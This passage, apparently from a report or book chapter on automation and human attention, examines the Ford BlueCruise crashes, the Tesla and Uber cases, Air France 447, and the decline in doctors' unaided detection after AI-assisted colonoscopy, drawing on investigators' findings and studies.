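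The driver's glances at the road were too short to help much, because a stationary car at night looks much like a moving one until it visibly grows larger, which takes time to notice. Drivers are also more likely to miss hazards they don't expect. The NTSB cites an experiment by Kosovicheva and colleagues in which people briefly viewed road scenes, only 1% of which contained a hazard. They missed 57% of the hazards, although these were obvious. This is the rare-target effect again, and a driver on a quiet highway at ten at night has little reason to expect a parked car.

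The driver had received two alerts for looking away, 29 seconds and 8 seconds before the crash. The second came early enough for him to stop, since the car was still about 270 metres from the Honda and a driver who took 2.7 seconds to start braking, the average in takeover experiments, could have stopped in roughly 150 metres. He must have looked up, because the alert ended, but three seconds later he was looking at the screen again. An earlier alert might not have helped much if its effect wore off as quickly.

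### Adding up the glances

Euro NCAP, a European organisation that rates car safety, has stricter rules for monitoring systems in cars that seek its top rating.

| | Ford Mach-E, 2022 | Euro NCAP |
|---|---|---|
| One long look away | Alert after 5 s | Alert after 3 s |
| Repeated short looks away | Not added up | Detected at 10 s in total within 30 s |
| Look at the road that resets the count | 0.2 s | 2 s |
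| Phone held at the top of the wheel | Not detected | Must be detected |

The NTSB calculates that the San Antonio driver looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds before the crash. It adds the final four seconds to the five or eight seconds he must have looked away before each alert. That total is too high, because most of the look that set off the first alert came more than 30 seconds before the crash. The data show that he looked away for about 10 to 13 of the last 30 seconds, though he may have looked away at other times too.

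Even so, a rule that added up his glances away from the road would probably have produced a different result. Both long looks fell within the 30 seconds that ended with the second alert, so the total would have reached ten seconds by then at the latest. The system could then have treated him as persistently distracted and kept warning him until he had watched the road for two full seconds, which he did not do in any of his three later glances at it. The three-second limit would also have triggered each of the earlier alerts at least two seconds sooner.

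This depends on what he did at moments with no detailed record. If he looked at the road for two seconds between the alerts, the count would have restarted. If he did so again just after the second alert, the count would have reached only four seconds by the time of the crash, and the stricter rule would have missed him as well. A driver can also get around the stricter rule deliberately. If she repeatedly looked away for 2.9 seconds and back for 2, she would avoid an alert while looking away 59% of the time.

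Stricter rules about where drivers look also cause more false alarms. If only looking through the windshield counts as watching the road, a driver who checks her mirrors and blind spot in heavy traffic accumulates time looking away even though she is driving well. Designers should probably treat mirrors separately to avoid alarm fatigue.

### Philadelphia

The second crash happened eight days later, at 3:16 a.m., in a work zone on Interstate 95. A Toyota Prius had broken down in the left lane, and the driver of a Hyundai Elantra had stopped behind it to help. The Ford hit the Elantra at 72 mph, where the limit was 45. The crash killed the Prius driver, who was standing beside the cars, and the Elantra driver, who was getting out of the car.

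The monitoring system classified the 23-year-old Ford driver's gaze, with high confidence, as on the windshield for all of the last five seconds before the crash. But a photograph the camera took two seconds before the crash shows her holding a dark rectangular object, probably a phone, at the top of the steering wheel.

Investigators tested whether the system would mistake looking at a phone in that position for looking at the road. At a Ford facility in November 2024, they put a man in a parked Mach-E, matched his posture to the photograph and connected a display that showed how the software classified his gaze. He looked at a phone held at the top of the wheel, once upright and once sideways. Both times, the software classified him as looking through the windshield. When he put the phone down and looked at a marker on top of the wheel, the software correctly classified his gaze as on the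 instruments. The camera could not see the phone, which was in almost the same direction as the road.

The test showed that a driver could use a phone this way without an alert, but it involved only one man in a stationary car, so it cannot show how often drivers do this or how reliably it works. It is less certain that the driver in the crash was doing so. Investigators never gained access to her phone, and the records show no call or text at the time of the crash, though they would not show use of other apps.

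She was drunk, which is enough to explain the crash without the phone. The NTSB estimates her blood alcohol at 0.14 to 0.19 grams per decilitre, around twice the 0.08 at which Pennsylvania presumes impairment, and cannabis may have made her condition worse. Someone in that state can look straight at a stopped car and fail to react, and a system that checks only the direction of gaze would classify her as attentive. In a story carried by WDBO in March 2026, the Associated Press reported that she faced a pending charge of DUI homicide.

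Higher speed left every driver less time to react. The curve and crest of the road limited the view to about 160 metres, which a car covers in five seconds at 71 mph and nearly eight at 45. A car ahead of the Ford may have hidden the Elantra for part of that time, until the car ahead swerved out of the lane. The NTSB thinks an attentive driver at the speed limit would probably have had time to at least begin avoiding the Elantra. That seems fair, but avoiding it would not have been easy. The driver who swerved saw the stopped cars but still lost control and hit the barriers on both sides.

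BlueCruise could have limited the car's speed through an optional cruise control that follows posted limits, but the driver apparently wasn't using it. Even if she had been, it would have allowed 65 mph in the work zone, because Ford let drivers set it up to 20 mph above the limit.

### Why the cars did not brake

Ford designed the cruise control to ignore stationary vehicles at speeds above 65 mph. At long range, the sensors can mistake a sign or a bridge support for a stopped car, and sudden braking for no reason is dangerous on a highway. Ford accepted missed detections to avoid these false alarms. The owner's manual included a warning that cruise control was not a crash avoidance system, but did not describe this limitation.

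Automatic emergency braking is a separate system, and it stayed on in both cars. It brakes only when the combined camera and radar data indicate a hazard with high confidence. In Philadelphia, the sensors registered the Elantra as a stationary vehicle 0.4 seconds before impact, with the lowest possible confidence. Ford told investigators that it would not expect systems of this generation to react to a stopped car at night and highway speed.

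In both crashes, an attentive driver was the only dependable protection. Even late braking would have helped. The NTSB calculates that if a car travelling at 74 mph brakes hard 45 metres before a stopped vehicle, it slows to about 39 mph by the time it hits. In one study of crash data, the risk of serious or fatal injury in a rear-end collision was about 76% at 74 mph and under 1% at 39 mph.

Starting in September 2029, a US rule will require emergency braking in most new vehicles to avoid hitting a stopped vehicle at speeds up to 62 mph, including at night. That requirement would have covered the Philadelphia crash if the driver had kept to the speed limit. Between 62 and 90 mph, the rule requires the brakes to activate but does not specify how much they must slow the car.

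### What drivers do under partial automation

The NTSB concluded that both drivers had relied too much on the automation. Two crashes are weak evidence for that, since people also crash ordinary cars while reading a map or driving drunk. Studies of drivers on real roads provide a better comparison. According to the NTSB's summary of these studies, people using Level 2 systems handle phones and other devices more, and look away from the road for longer at a time, than when they drive manually.

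Better automation seems to make drivers less attentive. In a four-week trial, Reagan and colleagues compared two generations of a system from the same carmaker. The newer one could steer for longer without interruption, and its drivers spent considerably more effort on other activities, as one would expect from the complacency experiments.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body, surveyed owners of three manufacturers' systems. Depending on the make, 12% to 52% were comfortable treating their car as fully self-driving. Owners who were more comfortable doing so also reported doing more things unrelated to driving. All of the systems required constant supervision, so the differences between makes are probably due partly to design and marketing.

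Mueller and colleagues, from the IIHS and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, studied how drivers respond to reminders over time. The drivers used a system that required hands on the wheel, and on average they received a first hands-off warning every 3.2 miles, or about every three minutes at 65 mph. Jennifer Homendy, the NTSB's chair, adds in *Opening Remarks on the Fatal Crashes* that drivers learned the sequence of warnings and found gaps when they could do other things.

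A fixed timer lets drivers learn exactly how long they can ignore the road. There is no evidence that the San Antonio driver was deliberately using the timer this way, and his glances look like those of someone reading a map. But a driver who had learned Ford's rule perfectly could behave just as he did. As in the Volvo track experiments, reminders seem to control what the car measures better than they keep the driver ready to act.

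Ford saw signs of driver confusion before it sold BlueCruise. Jacobs, in *Ford's hands-free BlueCruise under federal safety review following fatal crashes*, describes trials from Ford's development work. In one trial of a rival General Motors system, 80% of participants missed important cues when the automation switched off, and a quarter assumed that the car could keep steering if the lane markings disappeared. Ford changed its displays and the wording of its alerts as a result. Clearer displays help drivers know whether the system is on, which the San Antonio driver already knew.

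Homendy uses adaptive cruise control in her Subaru but leaves the automatic steering off, because she knows she would get distracted. Some carmakers take a milder approach and let the driver and the car share the steering. Research cited by the NTSB suggests that this keeps drivers more involved, partly because they can feel that the car's lane-keeping is imperfect. Shared steering works only if drivers keep their hands on the wheel, so it removes hands-free driving, the main selling point of a system like BlueCruise.

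### Uber's paid operator and Tesla's drivers

Professional operators, like car owners, can fail to watch the road. In March 2018, an Uber test vehicle in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed a woman who was walking a bicycle across the road at night. Uber was paying an operator to sit behind the wheel and watch for this kind of failure. The NTSB's 2019 report found that the operator had been streaming a television programme on her phone and had looked down for about five of the last six seconds before the crash.

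Uber's camera only recorded the operator, and supervisors rarely reviewed the footage, whereas Ford's system at least alerted drivers while they could still respond. Uber had also recently cut each vehicle's crew from two people to one. The operator was paid and had a clear duty to monitor the vehicle, but the work was long and repetitive, and she got no feedback.

Tesla's early system, Autopilot, judged attention by whether the driver was applying force to the steering wheel. The NTSB found that in the 37 minutes Autopilot was on before a fatal 2016 crash near Williston, Florida, the car detected force on the wheel for just 25 seconds. In 2023, Tesla recalled about 2 million vehicles, nearly all of its cars on US roads, to strengthen its checks on drivers using Autopilot.

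According to Claims Journal's *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (2026), NBC News found 43 videos that appear to show people asleep at the wheel of moving Teslas, 17 of them from 2026. Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi has asked whether NHTSA has tested what happens when something covers the cabin camera, or when drivers wear hats or sunglasses to defeat it. The videos don't show how common sleeping at the wheel is, and some could be staged. But if even a few are genuine, Tesla's safeguards sometimes fail to detect a driver who has fallen asleep.

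NHTSA has two open inquiries into Full Self-Driving, Tesla's more capable Level 2 system. One, which it stepped up in March 2026, covers 3.2 million cars and concerns failures to warn drivers in poor visibility. The other began in October 2025 after more than 50 reports of traffic violations and a series of crashes. Both deal mainly with the car's behavior, but they also bear on supervision because the driver has to catch these errors. Tesla says its systems require "fully attentive" drivers with their hands on the wheel.

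Some people use the automation because they doubt their own driving. Carscoops' *Self-Driving Tech Was Supposed To Be Safer*, summarising a New York Times report, mentions a 72-year-old Tesla owner who struggles to see at night and says her car kept her from hitting a pedestrian. She may well be right, but a driver who cannot see a pedestrian also cannot notice when the car fails to detect one. NTSB members expressed a similar worry about drunk drivers who think the system will get them home.

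Familiarity with a system can also cause trouble. Carscoops describes an American football coach who had used Full Self-Driving for years. He bent down to pick up his phone, wrongly believing the system was on, and his car veered into oncoming traffic. He survived with broken bones and a concussion.

### Is there a safety benefit?

Ford responded to the NTSB's findings by noting that investigators had found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise", as Skores reported in *NTSB says ‘automation overreliance’ contributed to fatal SUV crashes in 2024*. Ford also promised to seriously consider the recommendations. Its first point is accurate but doesn't address the NTSB's criticism of the monitoring system's design, since the system worked as Ford had designed it.

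Ford has also said that BlueCruise "is safer than driving unassisted" if drivers pay attention. This may be true, since a car that holds its lane and following distance can prevent some ordinary mistakes. But the main risk is that drivers won't pay attention, so a fair test would include everyone who uses the system, however attentive they are.

The best evidence on whether Level 2 systems reduce crashes is a 2024 IIHS study. It found that Nissans and BMWs with these systems did not crash less often than the same or similar models with only crash avoidance features, such as emergency braking. The study covered model years 2013 to 2019, before BlueCruise existed, so it does not rule out a benefit from newer systems with better sensors and cameras that watch the driver.

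The evidence for crash avoidance features is much stronger. Homendy cites an IIHS finding that rear-end crashes fell by 50% in cars with both forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking. These features work in the background while a person drives, so they do not depend on the driver's attention and do little to reduce it. A buyer who compares a new car with Level 2 automation to an old one with neither kind of system could easily credit the hands-free system with a benefit that comes from the crash avoidance features.

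Dnistran reports in *Ford’s BlueCruise Driving Assist System Hits 1 Billion Hands-Free Miles* that Ford's drivers had covered a billion hands-free miles by the autumn of 2026. The figure is of little use without a complete count of crashes and a comparison with people driving similar cars on the same highways.

NHTSA requires carmakers to report serious crashes in which a Level 2 system was in use within 30 seconds before the crash, but a company can only report the crashes it knows about. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later, from the driver's post on an owners' forum. It learned of the Philadelphia crash after a month, when the NTSB called. Between July 2021 and December 2025, Ford reported 35 crashes and Tesla reported 2,439. Tesla's cars send crash data to the company automatically, which probably explains much of the difference, so these totals are a poor guide to which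 system is safer.

### Standards for driver monitoring

The European Union has required distraction warnings in new car models since 2024 and in all new cars since July 2026. Unlike Ford's system, these warnings must also work during manual driving. Euro NCAP's stricter rules are voluntary, but manufacturers have a commercial reason to follow them because the rules affect a car's safety rating.

The United States has no equivalent requirement. The IIHS began rating the safeguards in Level 2 systems in 2024. Its tests check whether the system detects a driver holding an object shaped like a phone, and whether someone can defeat it by hanging a weight on the steering wheel. The magazine Consumer Reports has its own ratings, which sometimes differ from the IIHS ratings for the same car. Both rated BlueCruise favourably against its competitors, so the weaknesses these crashes exposed are unlikely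 to be confined to Ford.

In 2020, after a fatal Tesla crash in California, the NTSB asked NHTSA and SAE International to develop driver monitoring standards together, and asked NHTSA to make them compulsory. SAE never replied. NHTSA continued its own research and presented early results in November 2025, but it had not proposed a rule by the time of the BlueCruise report.

The NTSB closed those requests in March 2026 and issued six new recommendations.

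| Addressed to | Recommendation |
|---|---|
| Department of Transportation | Publish guidelines for designing Level 2 systems, including maximum speeds |
| NHTSA | Require cars to notify the manufacturer of reportable crashes |
| NHTSA | Require cars to record data on Level 2 systems, including alerts to the driver |
| NHTSA | Require monitoring that adds up short glances, distinguishes the road from a phone in front of it, and alerts drivers sooner |
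| Ford | Make the same changes to monitoring in its new vehicles |
| Ford | Keep emergency braking on during BlueCruise and restrict speeding |

It also repeated an earlier call for all new cars to detect drunk drivers and prevent or limit their driving. Such technology would probably have helped more in the Philadelphia case than any change to the glance timer. Congress had already set a November 2024 deadline for a rule on this technology, which NHTSA missed.

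The NTSB (2026) wrote to Ford, NHTSA and the department on 14 April, asking each to reply within 90 days, but none of them has to follow its recommendations. When the NTSB published the report, it listed its recommendation to NHTSA on driver monitoring as awaiting a response. It had already marked the one on data recording as having an unacceptable response, because NHTSA had not met similar requests from 2017.

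The recommendations to Ford apply only to new vehicles, so they would not change the cars already on the road. Ford is preparing a second generation of BlueCruise for an electric pickup called the Fathom. Levin reports in *Ford Is Coming For Tesla FSD. So Is Everyone Else* that the new system will handle highway merges and interchanges under the driver's supervision. Drivers will then have even fewer reasons to intervene on an ordinary trip, so the monitoring will have to improve along with the steering to keep them as attentive as they are now.

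## Manual flying skill and Air France 447

A driver using BlueCruise who looks up in time has to brake or steer, which she has done thousands of times, but an airline pilot may have to fly by hand at cruising height, which she has hardly ever done because the autopilot nearly always does it. The crew of Air France flight 447 had to do this on 1 June 2009, when the autopilot of their Airbus A330 disconnected at night over the Atlantic. The aircraft, flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, hit the sea less than four and a half minutes later, killing all 228 people on board.

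Searchers took 23 months to recover the flight recorders from the ocean floor. The BEA, which investigates air accidents in France, published its final report in July 2012.

### From autopilot to impact

An A330 calculates its airspeed from the pressure of the oncoming air, measured by three forward-facing tubes called pitot probes. Heaters keep the tubes clear, but in some high clouds ice crystals collect inside faster than the heaters can melt them. The measured speed then drops sharply, usually for a minute or two.

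The captain had just left the cockpit to rest, so two co-pilots were at the controls. The flying pilot was 32 and had 2,936 hours of experience, 807 of them on this type of aircraft. The monitoring pilot was 37 and had more than twice as many hours.

When the measured speeds became inconsistent, the autopilot and automatic thrust disconnected. The flight control computers also switched to a mode that does not limit the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. In normal mode, this limit prevents the A330 from stalling even if the pilot pulls the stick all the way back.

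The crew needed to set a suitable nose angle and thrust, then wait for the speed readings to return. Even in this mode, the aircraft would have stayed roughly level with only small corrections to keep the wings level. Instead, the pilot at the controls pulled the nose up to 11 degrees within about ten seconds, and the aircraft climbed at up to 7,000 feet per minute, losing speed as it rose.

| Minutes and seconds after disconnection | What happened |
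|---|---|
| 0:00 | The flying pilot takes the controls and pulls up; the stall warning soon sounds briefly |
| 0:11 | The monitoring pilot says they have lost the speeds |
| 0:31 | One speed display is correct again; the aircraft has lost about 50 knots |
| 0:46 | The stall warning starts again and continues for 54 seconds; the flying pilot selects maximum thrust and pulls up |
| About 1:00 | All three speed displays agree; the aircraft soon peaks at about 38,000 feet |
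| 1:37 | The captain returns; within seconds the warning stops, with the aircraft falling at about 10,000 feet per minute |
| About 2:12 | The flying pilot lowers the nose for a time, and the warning returns |
| 4:23 | Impact |

The sensor fault that began all this lasted about a minute, and the engines worked normally throughout.

### A stall warning that stopped

The A330's stall warning is a synthetic voice calling "stall, stall", followed by a cricket sound. It starts when sensors on the fuselage measure too high an angle of attack. These sensors need enough airflow, so the aircraft's computers treat their readings as invalid when all three measured speeds are below 60 knots. This prevents false alarms, and an airliner in normal flight is never that slow.

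Flight 447 was falling so steeply, with its nose still up, that the measured speeds dropped below 60 knots and the stall warning stopped while the aircraft was deep in a stall. When the flying pilot correctly pushed the nose down, the angle of attack fell, the speed readings became valid and the warning came back. When he pulled up again, it stopped. The BEA found that at least twice he responded to the returning warning by pulling up.

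A pilot who took silence as a sign of safety would therefore have learned to do the wrong thing. But the warning's stopping and starting cannot have caused the stall, because the warning had already sounded for 54 seconds without a break. The BEA thought that recovery was doubtless already impossible by the time the warning became intermittent. The cutoff probably did more to confuse the captain, who returned to the cockpit seconds before the warning stopped.

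### Training, surprise, displays and teamwork

Both co-pilots had practised responding to unreliable airspeed readings in a simulator within the previous six months, but at low altitude, without a stream of error messages, and knowing what was coming. Their stall training consisted of basic flying lessons and one or two simulator sessions at about 10,000 feet when they first qualified on the Airbus A320, in 1998 and 2004. Neither had trained in flying by hand at high altitude. At cruising height and speed, an A330's wing is only about 1.5 degrees below the angle of attack that sets off the stall warning, and a pilot who has practised only at low altitude has no feel for how small that margin is.

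Some of the flying pilot's training may even have misled him. Air France pilots memorised a nose angle of 12.5 degrees to use if a stall warning sounded just after take-off. The BEA suggests that he recalled this figure and applied it with maximum thrust at a height where it could not work.

The BEA thought that surprise explained the pilot's first sharp pull on the stick but did not easily explain why he kept pulling. He may have been concentrating on keeping the wings level. He had wanted to climb out of the cloud before the failure, and he may have thought the aircraft was going too fast, since he later tried to extend the speedbrakes. The investigators could not choose between these explanations.

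The investigators found that other crews had reacted in some of the same ways. When earlier flights lost their airspeed readings in cruise, no crew carried out the emergency manoeuvre for that failure, and almost every crew that heard a stall warning thought it irrelevant. Those flights stayed close to their intended paths, so it seems common for crews to ignore the warning but uncommon for them to hold the nose up while it sounds.

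The displays made the problem harder to diagnose. The computers had detected that the speeds were inconsistent but displayed no message about it. The screen listed consequences, such as the loss of automatic thrust, and gave a maximum speed but no minimum. An altitude alert sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds before the continuous stall warning. The pilots had no display of the angle of attack, the one measurement that would have shown them they were stalling.

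The flight director may have done more harm. Its two bars on each pilot's main display show where to steer, and on flight 447 they vanished and reappeared several times on their own. Four seconds before the continuous stall warning, they reappeared in a mode that called for a climb of 1,400 feet per minute. The aircraft's nose angle stayed close to what the bars indicated, so the flying pilot may have been following them. In the icing experiment, too, wrong information was especially harmful when the display showed pilots what to do.

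Teamwork broke down quickly. The monitoring pilot noticed the climb and asked his colleague several times to descend, but did not give him a height or nose angle to aim for, and soon went back to looking for the fault. He could not easily see his colleague's side-stick movements. He later took control, and the flying pilot took it back, both without announcing it. The captain had implicitly left the less experienced co-pilot in charge, although the other co-pilot was more senior and soon began to lead.

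The BEA lists these as contributing factors without ranking them. The faults in training and displays seem the most important because they would have affected any A330 crew. The BEA also criticised the assumption behind the emergency procedures, that pilots will first steady the aircraft and then diagnose the fault. The crew of flight 447 did not steady the aircraft, which made it impossible for them to diagnose the fault.

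### Which flying skills last

Bainbridge's argument that operators lose skills they no longer practise, a common explanation for this accident, fits it only partly. Nobody had taught these co-pilots to fly by hand at 35,000 feet, so they had no such skill to lose. But an internal Air France review found that some long-haul pilots had poor flying ability and that general aeronautical knowledge had declined. Long flights also offer little practice. In the 30 days before the accident, the flying pilot flew for 61 hours but made only two take-offs and one landing.

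Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested the idea more directly by putting 16 Boeing 747 pilots in a simulator. These were probably the same 16 who missed a quarter of their altitude callouts in the monitoring study. All had practised flying by hand extensively in their initial training. Eleven still sometimes switched off the autopilot to stay in practice, but only two also switched off the flight director.

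Their hand flying was mostly sound. On the arrival, they strayed more than 10 knots from 4 of 48 assigned speeds with the autopilot on, 11 of 48 when flying by hand with the flight director, and 7 of 48 by hand without it. These differences were not statistically significant, but the study had so few pilots that it could have missed a modest decline. Pilots had more trouble when they had to abandon the landing and climb away. They missed 12 of 32 assigned speeds in one of the two hand-flown conditions and 2 of 32 in the other.

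The pilots did worse at the mental tasks of flying by hand. Without the computer that normally handles navigation, only one of the 16 completed the route without a significant error.

| Navigation task | Pilots who got it wrong |
|---|---|
| Set the final approach course | 4 of 16 |
| Recognise the point for abandoning the approach | 7 of 16 |
| Stay above the minimum height | 3 of 16 |
| Fly the published heading after abandoning the approach | 6 of 16 |

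All but one of the pilots could still tune the older radio equipment, so they had not forgotten how it worked. But they lost track of where they were and what came next, which the computer and its map usually show them.

Casner's team also secretly disabled the system that reports instrument failures, then made instruments fail. The pilots nearly always said something was wrong. But when one altimeter was faulty, only 11 of 16 compared it with the others in the cockpit, and 12 drifted from their assigned altitude.

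In the test most like flight 447, all the airspeed displays were wrong. Fifteen of the 16 pilots slowed until the stick shaker, which vibrates the controls as a stall approaches, went off. At the first shake, 14 of the 16 correctly lowered the nose, but only five added thrust. Half of the pilots set off the stick shaker at least four times, and one set it off 13 times. The copilot in the simulator had been told not to offer advice, so a real crew might have done better.

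Mengelkoch and colleagues found a similar contrast between manual and mental skills in a 1971 experiment, which Casner's team cites. They trained pilots and then kept them from flying for four months. The pilots retained their physical control of the aircraft well but forgot procedures.

Pilots whose minds wandered more also did worse at the thinking tasks. The share of thoughts unrelated to the flight, sampled as in the monitoring study, correlated at 0.56 with navigation errors and at 0.76 with the number of stick-shaker stall warnings. Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots lose their thinking skills unless they follow what the automation is doing after they set it.

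That is plausible, but the study did not measure how good these pilots were earlier in their careers. Some may have always been weaker at navigation and less interested in it. With 16 pilots, a correlation of 0.56 is also compatible with a true value from about 0.1 to 0.8.

The more encouraging result, that hand-flying skill lasts, may not apply to every pilot either. Casner and colleagues warn that retention depends on learning the skill thoroughly. A pilot who trains mainly on automated aircraft might have less skill to retain.

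### Controlling and watching

Lost skill is only one reason for a poor takeover. Endsley and Kiris (1995) studied the out-of-the-loop problem by automating a navigation task with an expert system, a program that applies specialists' rules. After the system failed, lower situation awareness was associated with slower decisions. People's awareness depended heavily on how much control they had kept. The researchers concluded that people probably lose awareness because they process information passively while a machine does the task.

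The captain of flight 447 was not in the cockpit when the trouble started. When he returned, the aircraft was near the altitude at which he had left it, but it was falling fast. The co-pilots told him they had lost control and had tried everything. The BEA thought he would have needed a full account of the previous minute and a half to make sense of the instruments, and that nobody had time to give him one.

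Kessel and Wickens (1982), in *The Transfer of Failure-Detection Skills between Monitoring and Controlling Dynamic Systems*, found that people who control a system notice its faults faster and more accurately than people who watch it. Their earlier paper, *The Internal Model*, describes in detail what seems to be the same experiment. Eighteen students either used a hand control to keep a cursor on a moving target or watched an autopilot do it. Every so often the cursor began to respond differently and became harder to keep steady, and the students had to pull a trigger when they noticed.

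After three days, some students changed roles. Those who had controlled the cursor were better monitors than people new to the task. Three days of monitoring did not have that effect, and gave people no lasting advantage when they took over the controls. But the former controllers still detected faults less well than people who were controlling the cursor at the time, so experience explained only part of the difference.

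Kessel and Wickens attribute much of the controllers' advantage to information from the hand. Controllers can feel themselves working harder when the system changes and can move the control to see how the system responds, while monitors have only the display. If this is right, it supports Bainbridge's worry about later generations who never did the work by hand. However, the groups seem to have had only about six students each, and following a cursor for a few days is very different from a flying career.

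The A330's controls also give pilots less physical feedback than those of a conventional aircraft, where a pilot has to pull harder and harder as a stall approaches. In the mode that flight 447 was in, the aircraft could slow towards a stall without any such pull, and the BEA thinks this may have helped to hide the danger from the flying pilot. Flying manually may not protect against this kind of error if the controls give the pilot so little information.

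### Practising for surprise

Airlines often rehearse emergencies, but this may do little to prepare pilots for emergencies they don't expect. Casner, Geven and Williams found in 2013 that airline pilots responded well to emergencies presented in the usual training format. When the same emergencies came unexpectedly, their responses were worse and varied much more from pilot to pilot. In the 2014 study, seven of the 16 pilots said their airline training at least sometimes included puzzling instrument readings, but they handled the instrument failures no better than the others.

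*Rebuilding Stall Defenses* (2022) quotes the training expert Carbaugh, who describes stall training as a scripted exercise that pilots flew with precision to pass a test. Instructors often told them to apply full power and lose as little height as possible. That prolongs a stall, because the wing recovers only when the pilot lowers the nose. Most real stalls happen high enough for the aircraft to lose height safely.

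A simulator can reproduce the fault more easily than the shock, because pilots who arrive for a session on engine failures expect an engine to fail. Varying which fault occurs and when is the obvious improvement, since trainees then have to work out what is happening before they choose a procedure. This approach resembles the experiment by Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, in which people checked a computer aid more carefully after experiencing its mistakes than after being warned about them.

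There is less evidence on whether training can reduce the startle itself. Gillen set out to test this with working airline pilots in *A study evaluating if targeted training for startle effect*, and notes that they have historically been difficult to study. This may be one reason so many findings in this field come from students or from groups of one or two dozen pilots.

### Fewer accidents

Strauch's accident figures show that airline flying has become much safer as automation has spread. If automation were making pilots much worse, one might expect flying to have become less safe.

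But the accident rate depends both on how often crews face an emergency and on how often they mishandle it. The figures below are invented to show how one can fall while the other rises.

| | Emergencies per million flights | Share mishandled | Accidents per million flights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less automation | 100 | 1% | 1 |
| More automation | 10 | 5% | 0.5 |

In this example, accidents have halved even though each crew is five times as likely to fail when it has to act. A passenger should prefer the second airline, but its managers should still worry about the 5% failure rate, because better training could reduce it without giving up any automation. The real accident rate cannot show whether this has happened, because it also reflects the other improvements that Strauch credits.

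### Rules on hand flying

In 2013 the FAA encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand when conditions are suitable, because continuous use of automation could weaken their ability to recover an aircraft quickly. In its 2022 guidance on flight path management, the FAA also asked airlines to give pilots opportunities to fly by hand. Airlines are not required to follow either recommendation.

This advice is sensible, but following it mostly exercises the skill that Casner and colleagues found best preserved. They doubt that steering by the flight director's bars does much to maintain even a pilot's ability to read the instruments. To practise the weaker skills, pilots would also have to switch off the flight director, keep track of their own position and diagnose faults, and some of this is safer in a simulator.

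US training rules are binding and go further. Since 2019, airlines have had to train pilots to fly by hand at low speed and after losing reliable airspeed, and to recover from a full stall. Simulators had to improve first, because earlier training had stopped at the approach to a stall. *Evaluation of Stall Models for Training* describes a test of three ways to simulate a full stall in a Boeing 737. Test pilots who had stalled the real aircraft judged the simulations before airline pilots tried them.

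The BEA had asked Europe's regulator for regular exercises of this kind, including at high altitude. It also asked European and US regulators to consider requiring a display of the angle of attack.

### The case against Air France and Airbus

French courts have had to decide how far Air France and Airbus were at fault for the accident. Airlines had reported iced probes before 2009. Air France had fitted a newer model to the first of its aircraft on 30 May, two days before the accident. According to AP's *Brazilian grieving father says justice still missing* (2026), Airbus had known of problems with this type of probe since at least 2002.

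A Paris court acquitted Air France and Airbus of manslaughter in April 2023. It found that they had been negligent, but that nobody could prove a definite causal link to the crash. Prosecutors had themselves asked for an acquittal, but changed their position on appeal. According to Estado de Minas' *Decisão judicial sobre acidente aéreo Rio-Paris será emitida em maio* (2025), they accused Airbus of underestimating the failures and not informing crews properly, and Air France of not training pilots to handle iced probes. They requested convictions on 26 November 2025 (Bir, 2026, *Air France, Airbus found guilty of manslaughter in 2009 plane crash*).

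The appeal court convicted both companies on 21 May 2026 and fined each the maximum of €225,000. AFP's *Air France, Airbus Convicted Of Manslaughter In 2009 Paris-Rio Crash* (2026) quotes the court's finding that they were "solely and entirely responsible". The presiding judge, Sylvie Madec, said the lower court had overlooked the chain of causes that led to the pilots' actions.

That conclusion is stronger than the BEA's, which included the pilots' inputs among the events that caused the accident. The two bodies had different jobs, since the BEA's recommendations carry no presumption of blame. The court's reasoning fits the evidence that other crews had ignored the same warning, but it is harder to reconcile with the fact that those crews did not stall. Airbus and Air France said they would appeal.

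## Doctors' skill after colonoscopy with AI

A Polish study found that within months of their clinics introducing AI, experienced doctors were detecting precancerous growths in fewer of the patients they examined without it. Their skill appears to have declined much faster than that of the airline pilots Casner and colleagues tested, who could still fly by hand after years of automated flying.

In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a flexible camera to the far end of the large bowel and inspects the lining while pulling the camera back out. The doctor looks mainly for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and removes them. The adenoma detection rate is the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later. But the rate also depends on the patients, since men and older people have more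 adenomas.

The AI marks suspicious tissue with a box on the video screen. The doctor still steers the camera and decides what to remove.

### Four Polish centres

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 doctors at four centres. Each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged nearly 28 years of experience. The centres installed the AI in late 2021, after which it switched on automatically on some days and off on others. The researchers compared colonoscopies from roughly three months before and three months after installation, leaving out the first 100 at each centre once the AI was in place.

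| | Colonoscopies | With an adenoma or cancer | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 795 | 226 | 28.4% |
| Afterwards, AI off | 648 | 145 | 22.4% |
| Afterwards, AI on | 734 | 186 | 25.3% |

Unaided detection fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After the researchers adjusted for patients' age, sex and warning symptoms, the odds of finding an adenoma were 0.69 times the odds before AI was introduced (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.89). From a starting rate of 28.4%, that would mean a fall to about 21.5%, so the adjustment made little difference.

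The doctors found as many advanced adenomas, the ones most likely to become cancer, per colonoscopy as before. They found six cancers in the first period and eight in the second. Advanced adenomas and cancers are both too rare for a study of this size to rule out a decline in detection.

### Other explanations for the fall

Poland suspended its national screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the freed capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. They performed 795 colonoscopies in the first period and 1,382 in the second. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), suggested that tired or hurried doctors might find less. The study had no data on how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel. Zhou considers this omission important in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*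 (2025).

The second period also had a higher proportion of men, which should raise the detection rate, but the median patient was three years younger, which should lower it. The researchers adjusted for age only by grouping patients as under 60 or 60 and over. They could not adjust for patients' reasons for having a colonoscopy, because they did not know the reason in 37% of cases.

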